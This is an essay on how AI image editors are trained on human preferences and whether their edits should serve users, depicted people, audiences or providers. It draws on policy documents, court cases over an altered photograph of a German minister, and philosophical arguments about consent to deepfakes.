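# Whose Interests an Image Editor Trained on Human Preferences Should Serve

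## How image editors are trained on preferences and whom their edits affect

An image editor is an AI model that takes a photograph and a written instruction and returns a changed photograph. A user might upload a picture and type "take out the parked car" or "make it look like evening". Such edits once took specialist software and a good deal of practice, but general-purpose chatbots now do them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models, including both edits and pictures made from scratch.

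Most published editors are diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it in steps into a picture, guided by the original photograph and the instruction. The model usually redraws the whole frame, so small unrequested changes are common, and people notice them most in faces. *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo* (Smith, 2026) describes an edit that was meant to add a dog but also altered a face.

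### How preference training works

Developers build these models in stages, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes the usual order. They first pre-train the model on a very large collection of images, then fine-tune it on examples of the desired behaviour. The model can then follow an instruction, but it may do so in many different ways, some of them ugly. Finally, developers use preference training to adjust the model so that it produces outputs that human judges, or a model imitating them, rate higher.

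Training an image editor on preferences starts with people judging edits. For *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026), judges saw a source picture, an instruction and two attempts at the edit, and chose the better attempt or marked the pair "same". Other teams ask for scores. In *EditReward* (2025), Wu, Jiang and colleagues asked trained annotators to give each edit two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how well it followed the instruction and one for how good it looked. These ratings yielded more than 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse edit.

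Having people score every picture an editor produces during training would be too slow and expensive. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second AI model that takes in the original picture, the instruction and the edit and predicts the score a human judge would give. They can use this model to choose training data. Wu and colleagues picked the 20,000 best-scoring examples from a larger, messier collection and trained an existing editor on those alone. The editor scored 7.1 out of 10 on a standard test, compared with 6.7 when trained on the whole collection.

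They can also use the scores to steer the editor directly, as *HP-Edit* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows on a small scale. People scored 50 to 100 edits for each of eight common tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers then took an off-the-shelf model that can read both images and text, and rewrote its scoring instructions until its scores closely matched the human ones. After that, training could run mostly without people. The editor made a batch of attempts at each request, the model scored them, and the training procedure shifted the editor towards the attempts that scored above the batch's average. Over thousands of requests, this raised the average human rating of the editor's work from 4.34 to 4.55, a modest gain for an editor that was already good.

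Large developers do the same thing with more resources. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, credits this kind of training with a 93-point gain in a public ranking based on head-to-head votes. By the usual formula for such rankings, the version with this training would win about 63 of every 100 matchups against the version without it.

The judges' criteria matter because they shape the editor. *HP-Edit* gives its top mark to edits that fully follow the instruction and look realistic and well made. The annotators for *EditReward* also marked down changes that nobody had requested, and the Qwen team rewards edits that preserve a person's identity. These criteria give the person in the photograph some protection, though largely by accident, since users generally want their friends to remain recognizable. But neither the *HP-Edit* nor the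 *EditReward* scale measures whether that person agreed to the edit or whether it will mislead people who see it later.

The raters also don't know the people whose faces they judge. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, argue that an anonymous rater can compare a face with a reference photo but may miss the subtle features that friends and family use to recognise someone. In their own study of likeness, they let only the subjects, or people who knew them personally, do the rating, a restriction that ordinary preference training doesn't have.

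### The four parties to an edit

The user is the person who gives the instruction. Users gain a picture they like with almost no expense or effort. They lose when the editor makes the edit badly, changes something they wanted kept, or refuses a harmless request (over-refusal).

The depicted person is a real, identifiable person in the photograph, who may also be the user, as Smith was. An edit can benefit them by improving the light or removing a blemish they wanted gone. It can also take away their control over how they appear to others, which can hurt even without nudity or malice. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes Rhiannon Morgan, a Welsh woman with a rare genetic skin condition, who opened a workplace newsletter and found that AI software had smoothed her skin and removed the redness and hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI only to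 rearrange the newsletter's images. Canva, the design company that looked into the incident, says its product does not retouch photos automatically, and the cause remains unclear. Morgan said the change had wiped out, in seconds, "the hospital appointments and bullying I've been through".

The audience is everyone who later sees the edited picture and may believe it. Audiences often benefit from edits, since a restored family portrait is easier to look at than a faded one. But they are at risk from deceptive edits, which lead viewers to a false belief about what the camera recorded. Most viewers will never know which tool produced the picture or what instruction it was given. Depicted persons and audiences are both third parties, meaning people who are affected by an edit but neither asked for it nor supplied the tool.

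The provider is the company that builds the editor and offers it to the public. It gains customers and revenue from edits that please users, so its commercial interest usually matches what users want. The two conflict when an edit brings lawsuits, attention from regulators or public disgust, as happened to xAI in early 2026 when people used its chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photos. Unlike the other parties, the provider also hires the judges, writes their scoring scale and decides which requests the editor will refuse.

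### Three cases

Suppose a woman asks an image editor to remove a dozen strangers from the background of a photograph of her family on a beach. She gets a nicer picture. The strangers never agreed to be in the original photograph, and the edit, if it affects them at all, gives them a little privacy. Relatives who see the edited picture may think the beach was quieter than it was, but that hardly matters.

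Suppose a man takes a colleague's portrait from the company website and asks the editor to show the colleague undressed. The result is a non-consensual intimate image, which is a real or fabricated sexual or nude picture of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's agreement. The colleague suffers nearly all of the harm, and the picture can be humiliating even if everybody in the office knows it is fake.

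In the last case, a campaign volunteer has a photograph of a rally in a half-empty square and asks the editor to fill the square with supporters. The candidate on the stage, who is the most recognisable person in the picture, may well be delighted. The edit harms the rival campaign and the voters who conclude from the photograph that the candidate draws crowds. Here the harm does depend on people believing the picture. If the volunteer had posted it as an obvious joke, it would be hard to identify anyone it harmed.

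The user may be satisfied in all three cases. If the editor did the work cleanly, a judge applying the *HP-Edit* scale as written would have no reason to mark any of them down. The requests also look technically ordinary, and clearing people from a beach takes similar skill to filling a square with them. Removing and adding objects are two of the eight tasks on which Li and colleagues trained their editor, and the "objects" in their data include people.

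Commercial editors use other safeguards besides preference training to deal with this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the product, describes separate checks on the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. Someone still has to create these checks and decide what they block.

### How well current editors keep a likeness

For some years, third parties had some unplanned protection because image editors were bad at faces. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey from April 2026, described a trade-off between following instructions and preserving the person's identity that no model had satisfactorily resolved.

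The gap has narrowed since. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, and Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* reported from early testing that image generators had struggled in the past to keep people and pets looking like themselves, and that the new model does "a much better job". This is a reporter's impression from a small trial, whose examples are a cat, a friend's tattoo and a logo. It fits OpenAI's own claims that distinctive features are more likely to carry through and that the editor is better at changing only what the user asked for, including over several rounds of edits.

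The previous generation of image editors had room to improve at preserving people's faces. Ren and colleagues assembled profiles of about 300 people and used face-recognition software to compare the faces in edited pictures with real photographs of the same person, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-Image-2, fell from about 0.71 at the start of a series of edits to 0.53 after four, and Google's Nano Banana 2 fell from 0.65 to 0.50. GPT-Image-2 also did worse on small faces, scoring about 0.71 on large faces but 0.56 on faces less than a tenth as tall as the picture.

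The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells an add-on that stores a profile of a person's face and supplies it to whichever editor the customer uses. The add-on did best in their tests, and with it GPT-Image-2 finished the same series of edits at about 0.70. Even discounted for the company's commercial interest, that result suggests that a user with a few photographs of someone can already recover much of what the underlying editor loses. Ren and colleagues say that developers of such systems should consider asking for the subject's explicit consent and providing a way to delete the profile.

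Better likeness makes an editor more useful in the most ordinary way. Few people want a family portrait with a cousin who looks slightly like somebody else. An editor that reliably left faces alone would have spared Smith an unpleasant surprise, and something similar might have spared Morgan. The trouble is that the same ability makes the undressed colleague recognisable to everyone in the office, and keeps the real candidate's face on the stage in front of an invented crowd. OpenAI concedes the point in its system card, which warns that the model's added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, political and sexual ones among them. (A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture or recording of something that did not happen.)

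Viewers also lose some of the clues they once used to recognize AI images. Axios found that AI pictures still sometimes carry visible hallmarks but that it is "definitely getting harder to tell". Adele Li, who leads OpenAI's image products, told the outlet, "I don't want to be able to see ChatGPT in the world." Li was talking about style and about letting users express themselves without a uniform AI look, but that look also helped viewers tell that an image was made by AI.

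### Whose interest should limit whose

When the user's wish conflicts with a third party's interest, which should limit the other, and who decides? More of the usual preference training will not answer this, because the judges stand in for the user and score whether the user got a good result.

For now, providers mostly decide for themselves which edits to refuse, and their decisions differ. BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars or skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". Tech Times UK reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences at the first attempt, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini then refused to edit a second photograph. These few trials are weak evidence of how any of the tools behaves in general, but they show that providers can apply opposite policies to the same request about the same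 face, and that the person in the photograph has no say in which one applies.

There are four main views about what should replace or justify this. The first is that the editor should serve the user, as a camera or a word processor does, and the law should deal with misuse afterwards. The second is that nobody should alter an identifiable person's likeness in ways that matter to that person without their consent. The third, which has roots in newsroom practice, puts the audience first and would forbid edits that mislead viewers about what the camera recorded, or at least require people to disclose them. The fourth gives no party automatic priority and holds that edits should follow rules that everyone affected could reasonably accept.

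## The case for serving the user

If an image editor should serve its user, it is a tool for carrying out the user's idea, and its provider needs a good reason to refuse. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, made the fullest case for this view from inside a provider. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) explains the rules for the image feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. The feature could create pictures and edit photographs that users uploaded, and Jang's reasoning covers both.

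OpenAI had tried to stop its earlier image models, the DALL·E series, from producing any picture of a public figure. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before that year's US election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of five politicians, including Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Four months later, the company lifted the block on adult public figures. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety document for the new feature, cites possible benefits for "educational, historical, satirical and political speech". Jang described a wider shift, from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm.

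The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that less restrictive rivals such as xAI may have pushed OpenAI into this. Even if so, a commercial motive doesn't make the arguments bad.

### Who decides what people may create

Jang starts from the premise that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. After every launch, Jang writes, OpenAI's staff discover uses they had never imagined, along with some that seem obvious in hindsight. Willison (2025), a software developer who doesn't work for OpenAI, said the line about arbiters particularly resonated. The line appeals because a policy team has to guess what a picture is for, which the user already knows.

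But OpenAI's staff can't avoid that role, because someone there still has to decide what counts as real-world harm and write that into the safety checks. Allowing an edit is also a decision, and the person depicted has no say in it.

The argument works well for matters of taste, where nobody but the user has much at stake. It works less well for edits to a stranger's face, because it supports moving a power from the company to the user but doesn't justify the user having that power over the stranger.

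### Small benefits and imagined worst cases

Jang admits that OpenAI's staff often catch themselves asking whether anyone needs better tools for making memes when the same memes could hurt people. Jang thinks the question is unfair because it requires small, everyday pleasures to "justify themselves against hypothetical worst-case scenarios", which almost none of them can do. People are also more likely to notice a harmful picture, which makes the news, than a joke that nobody got to make. Jang mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards" for such unseen losses but finds it too morbid.

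This is Jang's best argument. Nobody should have to justify removing strangers from a beach photograph by showing that no edit to such a photograph could ever do harm. OpenAI's models produce more than 3 billion images a week, so even small pleasures add up to a lot.

But at the same volume, even rare harms affect many people. Nobody knows the true rate, but if one image in a million seriously hurt somebody, that would be about 3,000 people a week. The worst cases became real in the Grok scandal of early 2026. The pleasure and the harm also fall on different people, so a million good family portraits do nothing for a colleague whose fake nude is going round the office.

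So refusals do hurt users, and anyone who proposes one should take that into account. Refusing to edit any face would stop people from undressing colleagues in photos, but it would also block too many harmless edits. If the editor can tell the requests apart, it can refuse only the undressing requests, with almost no effect on ordinary users.

### When a refusal insults

OpenAI's model used to refuse requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" or "make this person heavier". Jang objects that these refusals unintentionally implied there is something offensive about Asian eyes or a heavy body. A user who wanted a portrait to look more like their own family would have received that message instead of the edit.

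An editor can also insult people by complying. In the BBC Wales trial, three of the tools followed the instruction "make this person normal" and so treated a scar as a fault to repair. Complying with the request for more Asian eyes could also be insulting, because the request may be a correction when users edit their own faces but a taunt when they edit a classmate's.

Jang's example is a good reason not to refuse requests merely because they mention a sensitive trait. It doesn't apply to refusals based on a lack of consent, because refusing to undress a colleague in a photo implies nothing bad about the colleague.

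### Blaming the person who holds the pen

A blunter argument is that whoever misuses a tool is responsible for the misuse. It became prominent in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok. VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* traces the best-known version to an X account called DogeDesigner, which compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen. Soap Central's *We're not kidding* quotes the post as saying, "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Elon Musk, who founded xAI, replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

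X's Safety account repeated the warning. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticised the company for offering no apology for what Grok could do and for planning to purge users rather than change the tool. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

xAI has since acted on the principle. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) covers its lawsuit against a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make such material, one of the first cases of its kind. The company also says that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026).

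There are good reasons to hold the user responsible first, since the user picks the victim, writes the instruction and usually passes the picture on. Punishing the user also leaves everyone else free to use the tool, whereas a filter hinders people who have done nothing wrong.

Still, the pen is a poor comparison. A person who can't draw can't make a convincing nude of a colleague with a pen, but Grok supplies the missing skill. xAI also runs each request on its own computers and can decline it, whereas a pen maker never sees what its customers write. Thirty-five US attorneys general told xAI that avoiding such harms was "your obligation", in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

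Punishment also comes late. Suspending an account doesn't delete the copies other people have saved, and the depicted person may never learn who made the picture. Musk's warning covered only illegal content, but a fake picture of a colleague in underwear is humiliating even where it is legal. The user is still to blame, but that doesn't show that the provider is blameless.

### Satire and the altered photograph of a minister

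The free-expression argument is that politicians will rarely agree to be mocked, so a strict consent rule would protect powerful people from those with the most reason to criticise them. Having a company approve each joke isn't much better, because companies need to keep governments happy.

A German case shows how hard it can be to identify satire. In February 2024 David Bendels, editor of a media outlet affiliated with the far-right party AfD, posted an altered photograph of Nancy Faeser, then the interior minister. The ministry had published the original for Holocaust remembrance, and it shows Faeser holding a sheet of paper that reads "We remember". Bendels changed the words to "I hate freedom of speech". An image editor can now make this kind of change from a one-sentence request.

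The local court in Bamberg convicted Bendels of defaming a politician and gave him a suspended seven-month sentence. Its judgment, AG Bamberg's *Verleumdung der Bundesinnenministerin durch ein verändertes Foto* (2025), depends on how a reasonable and unprejudiced viewer would understand the picture. The court did not consider how the account's regular followers, who might have been used to satire there, would understand it. It found that the new words fitted Faeser's pose, that the slightly wrong angle of the lettering was visible only up close, and that nothing in the post marked it as a joke. It therefore treated the picture as a deliberately false statement of fact, which German law on free expression does not protect.

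The sentence appalled people who had no sympathy for Bendels. *Editor of German far-right outlet receives suspended sentence* (Stroud, 2025) quotes criticism from Greens, liberals and the left as well as the AfD. In January 2026 the regional court acquitted Bendels. According to The European Conservative's *German Court Acquits Journalist Following Satirical Political Meme Conviction*, the presiding judge found that freedom of expression protected the post when read in its overall context. In *Strafverfahren gegen …………… Teil 1*, the AfD legislator Dierkes (2026) then asked Bavaria's justice ministry why prosecutors had brought the case. The ministry answered that the prosecutors had not properly applied the constitutional court's standard, under which the post reads more naturally as criticism of Faeser's policies.

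Two courts reached opposite results even though both had the finished picture, the caption and plenty of time. An image editor has only a photograph and an instruction to change some words, so providers have good reason to be modest about their ability to tell satire from defamation, and to leave hard cases to courts.

Satire may not need a picture that could pass for real. BGR, a technology site, objected in 2025 that cartoonists had never needed ChatGPT to mock politicians, and that people recognise a cartoon as satire. This is mostly right, but it underrates photographs. Bendels's picture stung partly because it turned the ministry's own publicity against it, which a drawing would do less well. The argument from satire applies only to people with public power, so it gives no one a reason to alter a colleague's portrait.

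### Who pays when the harm is uncertain

Nobody quoted here defends a tool without limits. Jang's stated aim is to maximise creative freedom "while preventing real harm", and Musk assumes in his warning that some content should bring punishment. OpenAI also ran its own checks on requests and finished pictures, so it never relied on the pen argument alone.

The limits are tighter for minors. Jang writes that whenever a decision involved younger people, OpenAI "decided to play it safe". At launch, it allowed no edits to realistic photographs of children. It also tuned the software that estimates age to treat doubtful cases as children, knowing that this would block some young-looking adults. In OpenAI's own test, about one in five of the pictures the software labelled as realistic photographs of a child were mislabelled.

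OpenAI was therefore willing to refuse harmless edits when a child might be in the picture. With adults, it accepted more risk to the depicted person so that users would meet fewer needless refusals. This view differs from its rivals in that choice and in what it means by "real harm". The edit that smoothed Rhiannon Morgan's skin in the workplace newsletter was neither sexual nor defamatory. A provider looking for real-world harm could easily have allowed it, though Morgan would surely call it harm.

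### The opt-out list

OpenAI's main concession to depicted adults was an opt-out list. Jang didn't want the company to judge who was "important enough" for protection, so the list would let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" decide for themselves. The system card offered this choice only to public figures, as did the form that OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) linked to that July.

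The opt-out is useful to an actor or a senator because one request should stop ChatGPT from producing their likeness for any user, and they don't have to prove harm first. However, it is hard to reconcile with the satire argument, because a politician who dislikes being mocked can opt out as easily as anyone else.

The opt-out list does far less for a private person than for a public figure. ChatGPT can draw a famous face from a name alone, which the list was meant to prevent. An office colleague is at risk because somebody can upload a photograph of them. To honour the colleague's opt-out, OpenAI would need to keep a record of their face and compare uploads against it, which raises its own privacy problems. A reader commenting on Jang's essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, but the published rules never offered one.

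An opt-out also works only for people who know about it. At the launch, BGR asked where the opt-out list was and why OpenAI hadn't announced it before releasing the tool. Two weeks later, a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) remarked that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. Someone who has never heard of the tool is even less likely to know than a politician with a press office, and would have to opt out separately with every other provider.

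Meta tried a much broader version in July 2026. Its Muse Image feature let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta didn't notify the people depicted and left them to opt out. Meta withdrew the feature after an uproar, and Cato Institute's *Meta's AI Image Tool Pullback Shows the Market* took this as evidence that the market can police AI without the government. The market did so quickly in this case, but Meta had enrolled a huge number of its own customers at once, and they found out. Someone whose photograph has been uploaded by a neighbour can't create a backlash like that alone.

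### OpenAI's rules since 2025

OpenAI still professes the principle. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that it wants to "maximize helpfulness and freedom, while ensuring safety". But its rules on likeness now give more weight to the interests of the depicted person and the audience.

The change is clearest in video. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video app Sora after King's daughter objected. The company accepted that, despite the free-speech interests, public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness (Fortune, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, the company tries to block depictions of public figures unless they have set up their own likeness in the app, which turns the opt-out into an opt-in.

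For still pictures, the July 2025 guidance told users not to edit images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, that would rule out brightening a group photograph until everyone in it had agreed. The current usage policies are more workable. Since October 2025, OpenAI has forbidden using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". In its two 2026 system cards for image models, the company doesn't mention the opt-out list, and it says that realistic political and sexual deepfakes of real people break its rules. The September card even includes "religious satire" among the categories to be "protected against".

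OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a compromise on elections. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has answered requests for scenes of election interference with cartoons instead of realistic pictures, so that people can still make their point without anyone mistaking the images for evidence. Bendels's picture wouldn't be covered because it had nothing to do with voting. Although a German court has found the picture lawful, making it with ChatGPT today would probably break the likeness rule, because Faeser never agreed to it and a viewer could mistake it for a real photograph.

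## The case for requiring the consent of the person depicted

OpenAI's likeness rule gives Nancy Faeser a say over a picture that a German court has allowed. On the consent view, everyone should have that say. If a realistic change to a recognisable person's image matters to that person, nobody should make it without their agreement, regardless of what the user wants or how public the photograph was.

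Editing a picture of someone doesn't touch their body or belongings, so it isn't obvious why it should require their consent. Philosophers who have tried to explain why have mostly written about deepfakes, especially sexual ones. Their arguments fit the case of the undressed colleague better than those of Rhiannon Morgan's smoothed skin or the new words on Faeser's sheet of paper.

### The face and the self

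*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) gives one explanation, based on Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Someone who makes a realistic picture of a colleague doing something the colleague would refuse to do uses that colleague for a purpose they reject.

De Ruiter thinks this Kantian account is right but that it doesn't explain why a fake of one's own face is so upsetting, because Kant locates the self in the mind and the will. De Ruiter therefore adds a claim from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people are their bodies rather than merely having them. Others know us largely by our face and voice, so a realistic fake interferes with how they come to know who we are. De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to "digital self-representation". They can't dictate how others portray them, but others may not manipulate their face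 or voice to depict them realistically in ways they would object to.

The women de Ruiter quotes, who had found fake sexual videos of themselves, describe this sort of shock. One of them, Kate, wanted to shout "That's not me!" In 2019, she thought Photoshopped stills were less of a threat than video because they could be obviously fake. Image editors have since removed much of that difference.

De Ruiter's account also covers the workplace newsletter, because the picture showed Morgan in a way Morgan rejected, even though nobody made Morgan appear to do anything.

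De Ruiter gives most weight to the depicted person's objection, but also considers whether a fake deceives viewers and whether its maker meant harm. The exact scope of the right is left to later work. People object to all sorts of things, so without some test of which objections count, the right comes close to letting them veto realistic satire of themselves.

### The private fake

De Ruiter holds that a fake sexual video wrongs the person in it even if nobody else sees it. This is hard to reconcile with an argument about how other people come to know us. Kirkpatrick (2026) develops this objection in *Deepfakes at face value*, using a case that the philosopher Carl Öhman invented in 2020.

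In a thought experiment by Öhman, someone makes a pornographic deepfake from a person's publicly posted pictures. The person can never find out, and nobody can ever share the fake. Öhman supposed that most people would still call this wrong. But most people also think that a private sexual fantasy about a real person is normally permissible, and it is hard to see how the two differ morally if the fake can never reach anyone. Öhman called this the pervert's dilemma.

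Öhman's solution was to judge the whole practice instead of the single picture. Deepfake pornography is mostly made by men and mostly depicts women, and the practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects. Sexual fantasy isn't tied to one sex in that way. Öhman accepted that one private fake, taken in isolation, is no worse than a fantasy.

That leaves the woman in the picture with no complaint of her own, only a share in one that belongs to women in general. Kirkpatrick adds that a private fake would also wrong a rich, straight, white man, which gender oppression can't explain.

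Kirkpatrick's own answer is that people can wrong each other without doing any harm. A trespasser who walks through your house and leaves no trace has wronged you, because it was up to you who came in. Someone you owe £50 also wrongs you if they steal your chequebook and forge a cheque for that amount. They get only what you owe them, but they have made a decision that was yours to make. Kirkpatrick thinks it is likewise up to you whether anyone uses your face to make new pictures of you.

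Kirkpatrick distinguishes depicting a person from simulating them, so that the consent requirement doesn't cover every use of a photograph. You may show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, paint a celebrity in oils or draw a crude cartoon of a politician without consent, because human skill and perception produce the result. A deepfake needs consent because software builds it from the person's own facial data.

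That distinction is hard to maintain. A gifted painter could produce a photographic nude of the colleague, and the labour involved would hardly make the colleague mind it less. Even brightening a group photograph can run everyone's face through the software. Kirkpatrick could reply that brightening doesn't make anyone appear to do anything new, but smoothing Morgan's skin didn't either. Kirkpatrick also concedes a stalemate with readers who see nothing wrong with the private fake.

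*Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (Benn, 2025) uses a less contested case, in which hidden cameras filmed guests having sex in Airbnb flats. The guests agreed to the sex but not to the recording, so making a sexual image must require separate consent. Benn argues that consent is needed because others can recognise the person in the picture and because the camera recorded their actual body. Both can still be true after the picture is edited. Putting a filter over the secret recording, for example, does not remove the need for consent. Adding nudity to an ordinary portrait turns it into a sexual picture of that person, so it needs their consent too.

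Benn admits that at some point an image is no longer closely enough tied to a person to give them a claim over it. If someone used a single pixel of your photograph for the skin colour of a figure in a sexual picture, you would probably have no claim, and Benn doesn't settle where claims begin. The argument also depends on special requirements applying to sex, so it doesn't easily extend to edits involving a scar or a placard. For the undressed colleague, though, it is the most persuasive of these arguments, because nearly everyone already accepts its conclusion about the hidden camera.

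### The setting a photograph came from

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people keep a claim to privacy even when they are under surveillance in public places. On this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting. This gives a reason to reject the view, which the man might hold, that the colleague's portrait was free to use because anyone could see it on the company website.

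Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, says to look at who is passing on information, about whom and to whom, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it moves. A company shows clients an employee's portrait so that they can recognise the person they are dealing with. The man has changed who receives the portrait and the conditions on which it reached the public.

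Information can be shared with consent, but also in confidence, in exchange for something, or because the law requires it. Nissenbaum therefore supports a looser rule than de Ruiter does. Under her rule, relatives who crop and brighten each other's holiday pictures needn't ask every time, because families already do this and nobody minds.

New technology often breaks old expectations, sometimes for the better. Nissenbaum would then ask who gains and who loses, whether that is fair, and whether the change serves the purposes of the setting. Editing a photo to undress an employee harms the employee, is unfair, and does not serve the purposes of a workplace.

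*Privacy Norms and Preferences for Photos Posted Online* provides some evidence that the expectations exist. It reports a survey in which 279 people judged hypothetical situations. The survey found that people share expectations about the privacy of online pictures, and that these depend on the social context.

Edits are newer, and expectations about them are less settled. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that in such cases contextual integrity requires a comparison with an older practice, and that companies with good lawyers will tend to win the argument over which one to use. An image editor could be compared to a darkroom, a portrait painter or a gossip column, and each comparison suggests a different rule.

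Nissenbaum's theory also doesn't fully account for the worst edits. Benn points out that a fake nude exposes no private fact, because the body in it isn't the person's own. The theory therefore explains why it is wrong to put the portrait into the editor better than it explains why the resulting picture is wrong.

### Making, keeping and sharing

Sharing a fake is the easiest of these to condemn. It can damage the colleague's reputation and make them less comfortable at work, and de Ruiter's point about identity applies fully once other people have seen the picture. Some philosophers whom Kirkpatrick discusses condemn only the sharing. They think it is not obvious that a person who makes a fake and keeps others from seeing it does anything inherently wrong.

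Kirkpatrick and Benn give the clearest grounds for objecting to the making of an image even if no one shares it. Some European regulators have also considered how images are made. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes how they treated Grok's sexualised edits as possibly unlawful processing of personal data, and not just as offensive content for a platform to remove. Processing happens when the editor makes the picture, whether or not anyone posts it.

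Keeping the pictures gets the least attention. A stored picture can leak, or its owner can decide to share it after a quarrel. Consent can also end, since a couple may agree to an intimate edit and then separate. Kirkpatrick holds that anyone who even looks at an intimate picture outside the setting its subject agreed to takes part in the wrong, which suggests that the former partner should delete it.

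The provider of an image editor has good reason to refuse to make a fake, even if the editor plays no part in sharing it and a perfectly private fake would be innocent. Öhman's private fake can exist only in a thought experiment. A real one is a file on a phone, which its owner can send in seconds and somebody else can find.

Public opinion follows a similar order. When researchers asked Americans to imagine fake sexual pictures of themselves, they objected strongly to someone making the pictures and even more strongly to someone sharing them. Some were more tolerant of people who merely seek out such material. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender, attitudes to sexual consent, and relationship to the imagined maker. These findings give some support to Öhman's guess about what most people think, which Öhman admitted having no data for.

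The Conversation article *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, written by a criminologist, warns that such laws can restrict sexual fantasy. That is a reason to be cautious about prison sentences, but it isn't an objection to a provider refusing to make the picture, since the person who asked for it can still imagine it.

### Three ways of getting consent

Some technical researchers favor requiring consent. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a study of how diffusion editors trade off one quality against another, recommends explicit consent for portrait edits of identifiable people and opt-outs for private individuals as well as public figures.

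The simplest rule is that users should ask the person depicted first, as OpenAI advised in July 2025. The provider never learns whether they asked, so the rule depends entirely on users following it.

A provider can instead make users declare that they have consent. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this for its video tool Sora. Anyone who uploaded a photograph of people to turn into a video had to attest that those people had agreed. OpenAI also applied stricter checks to these videos than to those made with its own likeness feature, and put a watermark on every one that users shared.

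With verified consent, the depicted person deals with the provider directly. Sora's likeness feature, Characters, came close to this. People set up their own likeness, chose who could use it, and could withdraw permission or delete videos at any time.

All three rules give the wrong result in the beach example, because they would obstruct the woman without benefiting the dozen strangers behind her family. She doesn't know the strangers' names, so she can't ask for their consent. She would have to make a false declaration to get her picture, and a verification requirement would make the edit impossible.

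A man who wants to edit a colleague's portrait to undress them won't ask for their consent first. If the editor only requires him to declare that he has it, he may hesitate to lie, and the false declaration could count against him later, but ticking a box takes a second. Requiring the colleague to confirm would stop him, though verification is still imperfect because a bullying partner can pressure someone into confirming.

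None of these consent rules helps with the rally image. The candidate will consent in whatever form the provider requires, the added supporters don't exist, and none of the rules requires the voters' consent.

A sensible consent rule would therefore require more proof as the stakes rise. De Ruiter suggests accepting deepfakes made without the person's "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval". Under that standard, the woman could remove the other people from the beach without asking anyone. Smoothing a colleague's scar would require asking the colleague, and sexual edits would require verified consent or be prohibited. The drawback is that somebody has to guess what a stranger would mind, and the tools in the BBC Wales trial treated the same face differently.

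### Strangers, politicians, relatives, the dead and children

A stranger in the background has a real complaint if the user makes them look drunk. Removal can matter too when the person isn't a stranger. Cutting an employee out of a team photograph doesn't attribute anything to them, but it can suggest that they never belonged on the team.

When the person depicted is a public figure, Kirkpatrick's distinction protects a cartoonist but not someone who makes a realistic edit. De Ruiter's test would likewise give Faeser a complaint against David Bendels. A defender of consent can accept both results and say that the law rightly permits some wrongs. It seems better to say that politicians give up some control over how critics portray their public conduct, but none over sexual pictures of themselves.

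Family members rarely ask permission before editing photographs of each other. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) studied people who used AI to edit their own photographs as a way of remembering, and found that the edits could support a memory as the person felt it, while participants still protected the details that anchored identity. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the family setting mostly takes the place of explicit consent. It no longer does so if the family falls out, or if a relative publicly posts an edit meant as a private joke.

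The dead can't give consent, so de Ruiter would ask their next of kin, who are best placed to know what they would have wanted. When a Florida museum made a talking likeness of Salvador Dalí, who had no surviving relatives, the Dalí Foundation gave permission. Some people decide before they die, as Robin Williams did in a will that forbids commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. Relatives can disagree, particularly over money, and none of these approaches works for a long-dead stranger in an old street scene.

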